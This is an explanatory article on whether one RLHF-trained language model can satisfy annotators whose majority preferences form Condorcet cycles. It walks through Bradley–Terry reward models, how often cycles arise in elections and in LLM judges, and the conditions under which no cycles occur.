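# Can one trained model satisfy a population with intransitive or conflicting preferences?

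## What would it mean for one model to satisfy a population?

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Developers first train it to predict writing from the internet, then adjust its behaviour using people's judgements of which answers are better. Alignment is the work of making such a system behave as people want. The people who judge the answers do not all want the same thing, but the developer ends up with one model, so training has to combine their differing judgements into a single way of behaving.

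Social choice theory studies how a group, such as an electorate, should turn many preferences into one decision. It took its modern form with Kenneth Arrow's work in the 1950s, and *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues for bringing it into AI. In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when each person's own preferences are consistent. Whatever answer a trained model gives, most people could therefore prefer another.

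### Prompts, responses and preferences

A user sends the model a prompt, such as a request for advice about a quarrel with a neighbour. The model draws its response from a probability distribution over possible responses, so the same prompt sent twice may get two different replies. The model's policy, π, assigns a distribution to every prompt, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. Most of the theory fixes the prompt and considers a few responses to it.

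*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each annotator, meaning each person whose judgements count, can rank the responses from best to worst without ties or contradictions. Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C therefore also prefers A to C. Real people's preferences are less orderly, but the assumption is useful because any problem that remains must come from combining people's preferences, not from one person's inconsistency. The preference profile is the full list of each annotator's ranking.

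Developers rarely have the profile. Most methods use coarser information, the pairwise preference P(y ≻ z), which is the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. The margin is M(y, z) = P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). If 80 people in 100 prefer y and the other 20 prefer z, then P(y ≻ z) is 0.80 and the margin is 0.60. A positive margin means that a majority prefers y.

### From comparisons to a policy

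The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. The team split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine responses gave 36 comparisons.

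From the comparisons the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives each response a single number r(x, y) meant to reflect how much people like it. Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a given prompt it reads:

P(y ≻ z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(y) − r(z))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give an even chance. With β = 1, a one-point lead gives y a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The constant β sets how quickly the probability approaches certainty as the lead grows. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

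The last step changes the policy. The model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. Pushed too far, this produces text that exploits the reward model's mistakes. So the objective also charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood after imitating the contractors' own answers:

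maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[r(x, y)] is the average score over prompts and over the responses that the policy gives. The second term is the KL penalty, after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's responses, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part. The weight τ sets the price of moving. (Many authors write β for this weight or for its inverse, which has nothing to do with the steepness in the Bradley–Terry formula.)

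InstructGPT is an old model, but its training recipe is still used. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same three stages, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that in production developers repeat the loop, updating the comparisons and the reward model as they go.

People disagree when they compare responses, but most of that disagreement goes unrecorded. The contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data automatically, three PhD students who labelled the same pairs of responses agreed nearly 80% of the time. To save money, however, Ouyang and colleagues had only one contractor label most of InstructGPT's comparisons. A typical pair therefore has one person's verdict, which isn't enough to estimate P(y ≻ z). Some datasets lose the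 information later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that the public dataset HelpSteer2 at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores, and that its makers released the individual judgements afterwards.

Whether this loss matters depends on why people disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard method treats conflicting verdicts as noisy measurements of one shared judgement. Sometimes that is right, as when an annotator is tired or misreads the prompt. But people also disagree on principle, and then there is no shared judgement to measure. Fitting one score to their verdicts then settles the dispute much as counting votes would, using a voting rule that nobody chose.

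### A hundred annotators and three responses

Suppose that 100 annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt.

| Number of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A | B | C |
| 20 | B | C | A |
| 40 | C | A | B |
| 5 | A | C | B |

Everyone except the 20 people in the second row ranks response A above B, so A beats B by 80 to 20, a margin of 0.60. The people in the first two rows rank B above C, so B beats C by 55 to 45, a margin of 0.10. The people in the second and third rows rank C above A, so C beats A by 60 to 40, a margin of 0.20.

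This is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the model answers with A, 60 people would rather have C. If it answers with C, 55 would rather have B, and if it answers with B, 80 would rather have A. This population therefore has no Condorcet winner, which is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

Each annotator is consistent, since each row of the table is an ordinary ranking, but the three majorities consist of different people. Only the 35 annotators in the first row belong to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. They are the only ones who must prefer A to C because they prefer A to B and B to C. Five others also prefer A to C, which makes 40, while 60 prefer C to A.

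Populations with different rankings can produce the same three pairwise results. Suppose 35 of a different hundred people rank the responses A, B, C; 15 rank them B, C, A; 45 rank them C, A, B; and 5 rank them B, A, C. The results are again 80 to 20, 55 to 45 and 60 to 40, but now 45 people put C first and 35 put A first, where the table has 40 for each. A method that uses only pairwise preferences must treat the two populations alike, which is a problem for anyone who wants to give each group a share in proportion to its size.

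### Conflict without a circle

Preferences in a population conflict when people disagree, and they are intransitive when the majority preference forms a cycle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. The two are easy to confuse, but a population can have plenty of conflict without any intransitivity.

In the simplest case, 51 annotators prefer response A and 49 prefer response B. The population is almost evenly divided, but its majority preferences can't form a cycle, because a cycle needs at least three responses. A is the Condorcet winner, and a reward model that scores A above B agrees with the majority. The only problem is that this ranking goes against the preferences of the other 49 annotators.

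A third response need not change this. Suppose 51 people rank the responses A, B, C and the other 49 rank them in the reverse order. Every pairwise result is then 51 to 49, and the majority's order is A, B, C, which is transitive. Two annotators drawn at random from this population agree on a random pair of responses about 50% of the time, compared with about 56% in the population with the cycle. By this measure, the population with the cycle is less divided. A cycle does require some disagreement, since a unanimous population has its members' common ranking, but an overall agreement rate such as InstructGPT's 73% is poor evidence about whether cycles are present.

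### What counts as one model

"One model" can mean at least three things. In the narrowest sense, the model gives every user the same fixed response to the prompt. This is a natural requirement where consistency matters, for instance on questions of law or medication.

A fixed response can still try to cover the disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers, possibly in a single reply. In the example, such a reply is a fourth response, D, which annotators can rank anywhere among the other three. Some will like a survey of views, but others will think it worse than any direct answer.

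A looser reading lets the model choose its response by lottery, with the same probabilities for every user. Users may then receive different replies, but only by chance. For example, the model might give responses A, B and C with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, matching the shares of annotators who ranked each one first. Sorensen and colleagues call a model that matches a population's answers in this way distributionally pluralistic. Other lotteries are possible, and there are reasons to use one other than matching the population.

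On the broadest reading, one model means one policy that adapts to the user. This needs no new formalism, because a policy can assign different distributions to different prompts, and a prompt can include the earlier conversation or a description of the user. The developer still trains and runs a single network, but one user gets A and another gets C. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation, which steers a model to a particular user's values, as a case of this. It is reasonable to object that such a system is many models rather than one, but the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

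### What counts as satisfying people

"Satisfy" is at least as slippery. Four standards recur in the literature, and they can pull apart even in very small examples.

One standard for the reward model is that its scores should agree with every majority. Liu and colleagues require that r(y) > r(z) whenever more than half the population prefers y to z. This is about the weakest requirement one could place on a score, since the gap can be any size. A reward model can trivially meet it for the 51 to 49 population. For the cyclic population, it would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers can satisfy.

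Under another standard, a model satisfies a population if no majority prefers an alternative to what the model delivers. Response A passes in the example with 51 and 49 people. In the cycle, every response fails, but a suitable lottery over responses can pass if we compare lotteries by their average margin.

A majority vote gives the same weight to a person who barely prefers A as to one who finds A intolerable. A third standard is therefore high average utility, where utility is a number for how much a response is worth to a person, on a scale common to everyone. Suppose that A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5 to each of the 51 people who prefer A, while A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0.9 to each of the other 49. Then A wins the vote, but its average utility is about 0.36, roughly half of B's 0.70. This gap can't be seen from the comparisons alone, because each one records only which response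 an annotator preferred and not by how much.

Averages can hide who gets what. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, yet many people would call the first response fairer. This motivates a standard that requires an adequate or proportional share for every group. An adequate share might mean that no group falls below some level of utility. A proportional share might mean that a view held by a fifth of the population gets a fifth of the responses, as in the lottery with odds of 40, 20 and 40. Even then, the annotators who want B get something else four times out of five. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a proportional model will often voice a harmful opinion if that opinion is common.

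Whether one model can satisfy a population depends on how we define both "one model" and "satisfy". For the hundred annotators in the table, whichever fixed response the model gives, a majority prefers another. A policy that adapts to the user could do far better by giving each person their first choice: A for 40 people, B for 20 and C for 40. No other policy would have higher average utility. This assumes that the model can identify the user and that nobody minds what the others receive. Ouyang and colleagues, who thought it impossible to align a system with everyone's preferences at once, suggested training models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. But they doubted that people would be indifferent to what others receive, since a model that suits one group may still affect everybody else.

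## How do intransitive preferences arise, and how often?

The cycle among the hundred annotators appears only when we count their preferences together. Psychologists have also looked for cycles in individual people's choices, and they disagree about the evidence because counting choices together can produce a cycle there too.

### One person, asked many times

The best-known evidence comes from *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered students pairs drawn from five gambles. The prize fell in steps of 25 cents from $5.00 to $4.00, while the chance of winning it rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. The chance was shown as a shaded sector of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Tversky expected students to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the first and last, where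 the difference was easy to see. Someone who does both will prefer $5.00 to $4.75, $4.75 to $4.50 and so on, but will also prefer the $4.00 gamble to the $5.00 one.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose initial choices leaned toward the predicted pattern. Each then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over several sessions. For most of them, the preferences they expressed more than half the time formed a cycle, as predicted. A second experiment, using descriptions of college applicants instead of gambles, gave similar results.

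A student might have a consistent ranking in every session but a different one from week to week. Adding up that student's choices over 20 trials can then produce a cycle, just as adding up the choices of a hundred consistent annotators can. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne argued that Tversky had used the wrong significance test. With a corrected test, they found a clear violation of transitivity in only one of the eight students.

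Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, turned this point into a test. Take any ranking of three options and ask how many of the relations "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" it contains. The answer is always one or two, because none or all three would make a circle. If a person's choices come from a changing mixture of rankings, the average must lie in the same range:

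1 ≤ P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) + P(C ≻ A) ≤ 2

A person with a fixed cyclic preference would score close to 3 or 0. With up to five options, the number Tversky used, some mixture of rankings fits the choice frequencies whenever every set of three options passes this test. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of intransitive choice in people and animals. They found that much of the data was consistent with preferences that change but are transitive at each moment.

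The hundred annotators score 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 1.95. One indecisive person could therefore have produced the same three percentages.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a person is consistent. Someone whose preferences cycled in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half would score 1.5 and pass easily. But the reanalysis does show that persistent cycles within one person are much less well established than Tversky's fame suggests. This makes it more reasonable to assume, as Liu and colleagues do, that each annotator has a ranking, although the same annotator might give a different one next week.

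### Any pattern of majorities is possible

Groups can certainly have intransitive preferences, even when every member's preferences are consistent. In *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (1953), David McGarvey proved that for any choice of winner between each pair of options, some set of consistent voters would produce exactly those winners by majority vote.

The proof adds two voters for each pair of options. If y should beat z, the first voter ranks y first, z second, and the other options below them in some order. The second voter ranks the other options first, in the opposite order, then y, then z. These two voters agree that y is better than z and cancel each other out on every other pair. The construction uses n(n − 1) voters for n options.

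The recipe needs six voters to produce the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A. Two rank the responses A, B, C; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Each majority is 4 to 2. With ten responses, the recipe needs 90 voters, and each majority is only 46 to 44.

McGarvey's theorem covers which option wins each pair, but not by how much. The inequality above limits the size of the wins, since the three majorities in a cycle can't add up to more than 2. The smallest is therefore at most two thirds. The other two can be large, as with the 80 annotators who prefer A to B. In the example, the smallest majority is the 55 to 45 result for B over C.

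### How likely is a cycle among three responses?

Intransitive preferences can arise, but they may not be common. Estimating how often they arise requires an assumption about how rankings are distributed in the population, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

The traditional assumption, which social choice theorists call the impartial culture, is that annotators rank independently and every ranking is equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a majority cycle, a probability of 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. As the number of annotators grows, the probability rises to about 8.8%.

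The probability of a cycle is 8.8% rather than 25% because the three majority results are not independent. If they were independent coin tosses, two of the eight outcomes would be cycles. But an annotator who puts A above B has probably put B fairly low, so the chance that this annotator also puts B above C is only one third. With many annotators, the three vote counts behave like normally distributed quantities with a correlation of −1/3 between each pair. The probability that the majorities form a cycle, in either direction, is then 2 × [1/8 − 3 arcsin(1/3)/(4π)], or 0.088.

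Liu and colleagues ran a simulation with a different starting point. They drew the population shares of the six rankings at random, treating every possible division of the population as equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. (The exact value is 1/16.)

The 8.8% and 6% figures are close, but they describe different populations. In the impartial culture, as annotators are added, the share of each ranking approaches one sixth and every pairwise contest approaches a tie. With 10,000 annotators, a typical result is about 50.5% to 49.5%. The 8.8% is therefore the chance of a cycle among near-ties, which a small share of annotators could undo by changing their rankings. Liu and colleagues' 6% includes populations with clear majorities, like the one in the running example.

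In a large impartial culture, the more responses there are, the more likely it is that none is a Condorcet winner. Niemi and Weisberg (1968), in *A Mathematical Solution for the Probability of the Paradox of Voting*, calculated this probability as about 18% with four responses, 25% with five and 49% with ten.

### Few annotators and very many responses

Elections have many voters and few candidates, but a prompt to a language model has practically endless possible responses, and a developer can pay only so many people to compare them. Liu and colleagues therefore fix the number of annotators, m, and let the number of responses, n, grow.

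They also drop the assumption that every ranking is equally likely. In their version of the Luce model, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, each response has a positive weight λ. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice the same way from the responses that remain. If A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1, the annotator puts A first with probability 3/6 and then B second with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 1/3. The reverse ranking, C, B, A, has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. With equal weights, the model reduces to the impartial culture.

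The same rankings can be produced by independently drawing a random finishing time for each response from an exponential distribution with rate λ, then ranking the responses from earliest to latest. Responses with more weight have a higher λ, so they tend to finish sooner. This method is useful because the order within one set of responses is independent of the order within a set that shares no responses with it.

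Liu and colleagues use that independence to show that cycles become nearly certain. Divide the responses into groups of three. With three annotators and equal weights, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, and the groups are independent, so the probability that no group has a cycle is (17/18) raised to the number of groups. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least 43% for 30 responses, 85% for 100 and 99.7% for 300. These are underestimates, because they ignore every trio that straddles two groups. In general, for three or more annotators,

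P(some cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. With equal weights the same constants serve for any number of annotators. With unequal weights, which must stay between some lower limit and some upper limit, the constants depend on those limits and on m.

(Four annotators need a separate argument. A strict majority of four is three people, so a cycle of three responses would need nine individual preferences in its favour, and four consistent annotators can supply only eight. Liu and colleagues use groups of four responses instead.)

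A cycle somewhere in a long list is not always a problem for a developer who wants to give one fixed answer. A Condorcet winner can sit at the top of the list while three mediocre responses chase one another round further down. The more damaging result is that the Condorcet winner tends to vanish too. Up to logarithmic factors, the probability that one exists shrinks in proportion to

n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

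where ⌈m/2⌉ is half the number of annotators, rounded up. The exponent is −1/2 for three annotators and −2/3 for five. It approaches −1 as the odd numbers get larger, and equals −1 for every even number.

The case of three annotators shows where the rate comes from. A response loses to any rival that two of the three annotators rank above it. Suppose each annotator ranks a response about k places from the top of a list of n. By chance, any two annotators will then share about k²/n of the rivals they rank above it. Once k is well above √n, there is almost certainly at least one such shared rival. To beat every rival, a response must therefore be in roughly the top √n of all three rankings, which has a probability of about (1/√n)³. There are n responses, so the probability that one of them wins is about n × n^(−3/2), or 1/√n.

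Earlier work had established most of this for equal weights. May showed in 1971 that the probability of a Condorcet winner falls at least as fast as 1/√n, and Sauermann found the exact rate for odd numbers of annotators in 2022. Liu and colleagues showed that the rate also holds for unequal weights. The probability still approaches zero if a minority of annotators rank the responses in any way they please, provided that the majority follow the Luce model and the minority rank independently of them.

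### A panel is not a population

These theorems seem to make cycles the normal condition of human preferences, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to represent them. But the Luce model has a property that should make us cautious. In a race between just two responses, the probability that y_i finishes ahead of y_j is

P(y_i ≻ y_j) = λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

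This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores equal to the logarithms of the weights and β = 1. More than half the population always prefers the heavier of two responses. If all the weights differ, the population has a Condorcet winner and no cycles, however many responses there are.

The theorems are about the particular m annotators who were asked, so there is no contradiction. A small panel often gets the population's preference wrong. If 60% of the population prefers A to B, a panel of three will have a majority for B about 35% of the time. A panel of 101 will do so about 2% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 practically never. With three annotators and hundreds of responses, the panel can err on thousands of pairs, and some of those errors will create cycles.

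A cycle becomes certain as we add responses while holding the number of annotators fixed, but cycles disappear as we add annotators while holding the responses fixed, with unequal weights. Suppose that 60% of the population prefers one response to each of 999 rivals. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, a panel of 600 people has a better than 99% chance of finding that this response beats all 999. Six hundred annotators per prompt is expensive, but far fewer than one might expect a thousand responses to require.

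The proved lower bound on the probability of a cycle under unequal weights also weakens as the number of annotators grows. For m annotators and n responses, the bound is 1 − exp(−q^m (n − 2)/3), where q is one sixth of the squared ratio of the smallest allowed weight to the largest. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, q is 1/24. With nine annotators, q^m is then less than one in two trillion, and the bound is too small to be useful unless there are trillions of responses. The true probability of a cycle may be far higher, but the near certainty in the theorem depends on having few annotators.

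Liu and colleagues would answer that, in practice, there are few annotators and endless responses. That is a fair description of the data, but developers presumably want to please the population that will use the model, and the annotators are only a sample of it. In a Luce population, a cycle in the panel's votes is sampling error, and fitting one score to everybody's choices is a sensible way to remove it. Some cycles will survive even in large panels, because as more responses share a limited range of weights, many of their weights become nearly equal. Those cycles involve responses that the population likes about equally, so ranking them wrongly does little harm.

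The running example is different. If the hundred annotators were a sample from a Luce population, the 80 to 20 result would make A's weight 4 times B's, and the 55 to 45 result would make B's weight about 1.2 times C's. A would then beat C with about 83% of the vote, but it gets only 40%. Sampling more people from this population would not remove the cycle, because it comes from groups with systematically different rankings. One group might care most about firmness, another about tact and another about brevity. The Luce model gives everyone the same weights and attributes all differences between people to chance, so estimating how often populations divide in this way requires data.

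### Cycles in elections and in human preference data

So far, studies of elections have not often found majority preferences that form a cycle. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Condorcet's Paradox*, collected 37 studies covering 265 elections and found 25 cycles, a rate of 9.4%. This rate combines small committees with large electorates, and it is probably too high for large electorates because researchers are more likely to write up an election if they suspect a cycle.

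*The Frequency of Condorcet Winners in Real Non-Political Elections* (Myers, 2024) uses a more uniform source, more than 10,000 polls from a website that lets groups vote by ranking. Cycles appeared in 17% of polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100 and 1.2% of those with at least 300. We would expect this decline if most cycles in small groups were accidents of sampling, though larger polls may also differ in other ways.

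Cycles are even rarer in film ratings. Mattei's *Empirical Evaluation of Voting Rules with Strictly Ordered Preference Data* (2011) built several million small elections from Netflix users' ratings and found almost no cycles. It also found almost no support for a common explanation of such results, which is that people's preferences line up along one dimension, such as left to right in politics, and that this rules cycles out. Evidently cycles can be rare even when preferences don't line up this way.

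Cycles do occur in large groups. Liu and colleagues cite Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), who found one in a poll that asked Danish voters whom they wanted as prime minister. A cycle like the one in the running example is therefore realistic, but uncommon if responses to prompts resemble candidates or films.

It is hard to tell whether they do resemble them from the data that developers collect. For most InstructGPT prompts, only one contractor ranked the responses, and a single ranking can't contain a cycle even if the population's preferences do. Other datasets compare only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three.

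*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) splits the average results of paired comparisons into a part that differences between the items' scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't, then tests whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce. The test can't detect anything if the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that no chain of comparisons returns to its starting point. With enough closed loops it can, and Singh and Davidov find persistent cyclic structure among American professional basketball teams. This doesn't establish that the teams beat each other in a cycle. If A beats B by an average of two points, B beats C by two, and A beats C by ten, no single rating per team can reproduce all three margins, but the teams still rank in the order A, B, C.

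### Cycles in language models that judge

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. Cycles in these models' judgments are easy to count because a model can compare every pair of responses as many times as the budget allows.

In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had two Llama 3 models from 2024 compare responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The 8-billion-parameter model gave intransitive verdicts in 10.8% of samples, and the 70-billion-parameter model in 7.6%. When the models judged only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. A judge that chose at random between each pair would give intransitive verdicts on 25% of trios, so both models did much better than chance but were far from consistent.

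The main experiments in the same paper suggest a mechanism that looks similar to Tversky's. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of responses that followed instructions equally well and rewrote one of each pair to sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. Judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when comparing the two directly, but gave equal scores in 85% to 93% when scoring each response separately. So when two responses are close on the criterion that is supposed to matter, a direct comparison often depends on something else. If that something differs from pair to pair, the preferences can form a cycle. Separate scores can't form a cycle, even if the population's preferences do.

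Another cause of intransitive preferences is that many models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes last. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4. Each model chose which of two tasks to do, rather than which of two answers was better, and then had to start on it. In choices between professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1. The study randomised the order, so a model that always took the first option would in effect choose between tasks at random, and a quarter of its trios of tasks would form cycles.

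More capable models had fewer cycles. Across the 20 models, the correlation between a general index of capability and the rate of cycles was −0.67 when the options were questions from the website Quora. Leaving out the models with a strong position bias weakened it slightly, to −0.60. But for the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25 across 13 models, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models because they consider a choice driven by position incoherent whatever its cause. But anyone using a model as a judge can deal with position bias by asking twice, with the order reversed. The evidence that capability reduces inconsistency not caused by position bias is decent for the Quora questions but weak for the professional tasks.

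Even a perfectly consistent judge would not show whether people's preferences are intransitive. It would give one ranking per prompt, as InstructGPT's contractors did, and those rankings would not reveal any cycle in the population's preferences.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), by Chawla, Thompson and Young, also makes a version of Regenwetter's argument, but for machines. It proposes that a model's inconsistent choices come from several consistent rankings, one of which determines the choice on each occasion. Chawla and colleagues asked seven openly available models to compare 50 items in each of four domains: jokes, moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. They posed every comparison in four wordings and both orders. In one trio of dilemmas, the model GPT-OSS 20B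 chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues first tested whether one ranking with random noise could explain such results. Under that explanation, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly every combination of model and domain failed this test, even with the wording and order held fixed. But a model can fail without having cyclic preferences. One that prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% and A to C 60% fails, although its majority order is A, B, C. The failures therefore don't show how often models have cyclic preferences.

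They then estimated how many rankings each model needed. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B, although their method becomes unreliable at around five. The estimate for human choices on the same dilemmas was about 2.6. Several models needed only one ranking in some domains, so the explanation doesn't apply to every model in every domain.

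Chawla and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that models have absorbed the differing values of the people who wrote their training data. But differing values probably don't explain all of it, because the result also appears in factual domains. Isotopes have only one correct order by half-life, yet Qwen 2.5 14B needed about 4.5 rankings for them, and OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for cities by population. The extra rankings there are more likely to be different ways of guessing.

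## Which preference profiles can a single score or a single answer respect?

If a population's majorities form a Condorcet cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward model can agree with all of them, because A would have to score higher than itself. Liu and colleagues prove that if there is no such cycle and no two responses tie, some set of scores agrees with every majority.

### Why cycles are the only obstacle

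If majority preferences contain no cycle, we can give every response a higher score than all the responses it beats in a majority vote. We start with any response, move to one that a majority prefers to it, and keep going in the same way. We can't return to an earlier response, because that would complete a cycle. Since there are finitely many responses, we must eventually stop, and we can stop only at a response that beats all the others. We give that response the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the process with the rest.

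Any population with a cycle has a cycle of three responses, so checking every trio is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. To see why, suppose the shortest cycle had more than three responses, and compare its first response with its third. If a majority prefers the third, the first three responses already form a cycle. If a majority prefers the first, dropping the second response leaves a shorter cycle. Either way, the original cycle was not the shortest. Ten responses form 120 trios, which can all be checked using the 45 pairwise results.

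The argument about trios needs the assumption of no ties. Suppose four annotators rank responses A, B, C and D in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, best first. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each by 3 to 1, so no score can agree with every majority. But A ties with C, and B ties with D, so no three of the responses form a cycle.

### From exact scores to no winner

A reward model only has to put its scores in the right order to agree with every majority. The Bradley–Terry model also requires the gaps between scores to reproduce the percentages. Odds multiply under this model, so if 60% of people prefer A to B (odds of 1.5 to 1) and 60% prefer B to C, the odds of A over C must be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%.

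Suppose that 60 people rank the responses A, B, C and 40 rank them C, B, A. All three majorities are 60 to 40, so no Bradley–Terry scores can fit them exactly. But any scores with A above B and B above C agree with every majority, so the reward model would get the order right even though it would predict the wrong percentages.

A population can also have a best response without having a consistent order. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which the first beats the second with 51%, the second beats the third with 51%, and the third beats the first with 54%. The fourth is a Condorcet winner because it beats the other three, with 53%, 52% and 51%. No score can agree with all these majorities, because the first three responses form a cycle.

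The same thing can happen with the hundred annotators. Suppose the model can also give response D, the survey of reasonable answers, and everyone ranks it second, just below their favourite. Only the 40 people whose first choice is A prefer A to D, so D beats A by 60 to 40. D also beats B by 80 to 20 and C by 60 to 40. D therefore beats all three other responses without being anyone's first choice, while A, B and C still form a cycle below it.

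This gives four classes of population, each containing the one before: those that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, those without a cycle, those with a Condorcet winner, and all populations. Each row of the table has an example that belongs to one class but not to any smaller one.

| Population | Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly | Some scores agree with every majority | Some response beats all others |
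|---|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, 69.2% prefer A to C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 people rank A, B, C; 40 rank C, B, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| The hundred annotators, with D second for everyone | No | No | Yes |
| The hundred annotators, with only A, B and C | No | No | No |

A population may prefer D to each of A, B and C but have cyclic preferences among those three. No single score can then represent all of its preferences, but D is still the best answer. A developer who wants the model always to answer with D needs a reward model that scores D highest. How the reward model orders A, B and C matters only if the policy still gives those responses some probability, as it will under a KL penalty.

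Liu and colleagues also describe how any set of responses, if there are no ties, divides into tiers in exactly one way. Every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one, and each tier is either a single response or a group whose members all lie on one cycle. In the example, D is the top tier and A, B and C form the second. A score can respect every majority between tiers, but it must violate at least one within any tier that has more than one response. The top tier is the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat everything outside the group. The population has a Condorcet winner exactly when the Smith set has one member.

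### Disagreements that can't form a cycle

Some kinds of disagreement never produce cycles, however many people are on each side. The best known is disagreement along a single line. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under them the median voter's favourite beats every alternative.

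In the running example, suppose B is the short response, A the medium one and C the long one. The 20 annotators who rank B first put C second and A last. If they ranked A second instead, everyone's preferences would be single-peaked, with 20 people favouring the short response, 40 the medium one and 40 the long one. If we then lined the annotators up by their favourite length, the two in the middle would both favour A.

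A must then win both of its contests. Against C, it has the votes of everyone whose favourite is A or something shorter, which is 60 people. Against B, it has everyone whose favourite is A or something longer, which is 80. The same argument works for any number of responses on a line. If a rival is longer than the median voter's favourite, the median voter and everyone who favours something at least as short will vote against the rival, and together they are a majority. If the rival is shorter, the same is true of the median voter and everyone who favours something at least as long. If we remove the winner, preferences over the remaining responses are still single-peaked, so we can repeat the argument to get a complete order without cycles. (An odd number of annotators rules out ties.)

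*A Possibility Theorem on Majority Decisions* (Sen, 1966) gives a more general condition called value restriction. Among every three responses, there must be one that no annotator ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle response last. The condition also covers populations in which everyone ranks the same response either first or last of the three.

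The proof by Elsholtz and List (2005), in *A simple proof of Sen’s possibility theorem on majority decisions*, shows why the condition works. Add the margin of A over B to the margin of B over C. Someone who ranks the responses A, B, C contributes to both, and someone who ranks them C, B, A subtracts from both. Everybody else contributes to one and subtracts from the other, so they cancel out. In a population of N people:

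M(A, B) + M(B, C) = 2 × (number ranking A, B, C − number ranking C, B, A) / N

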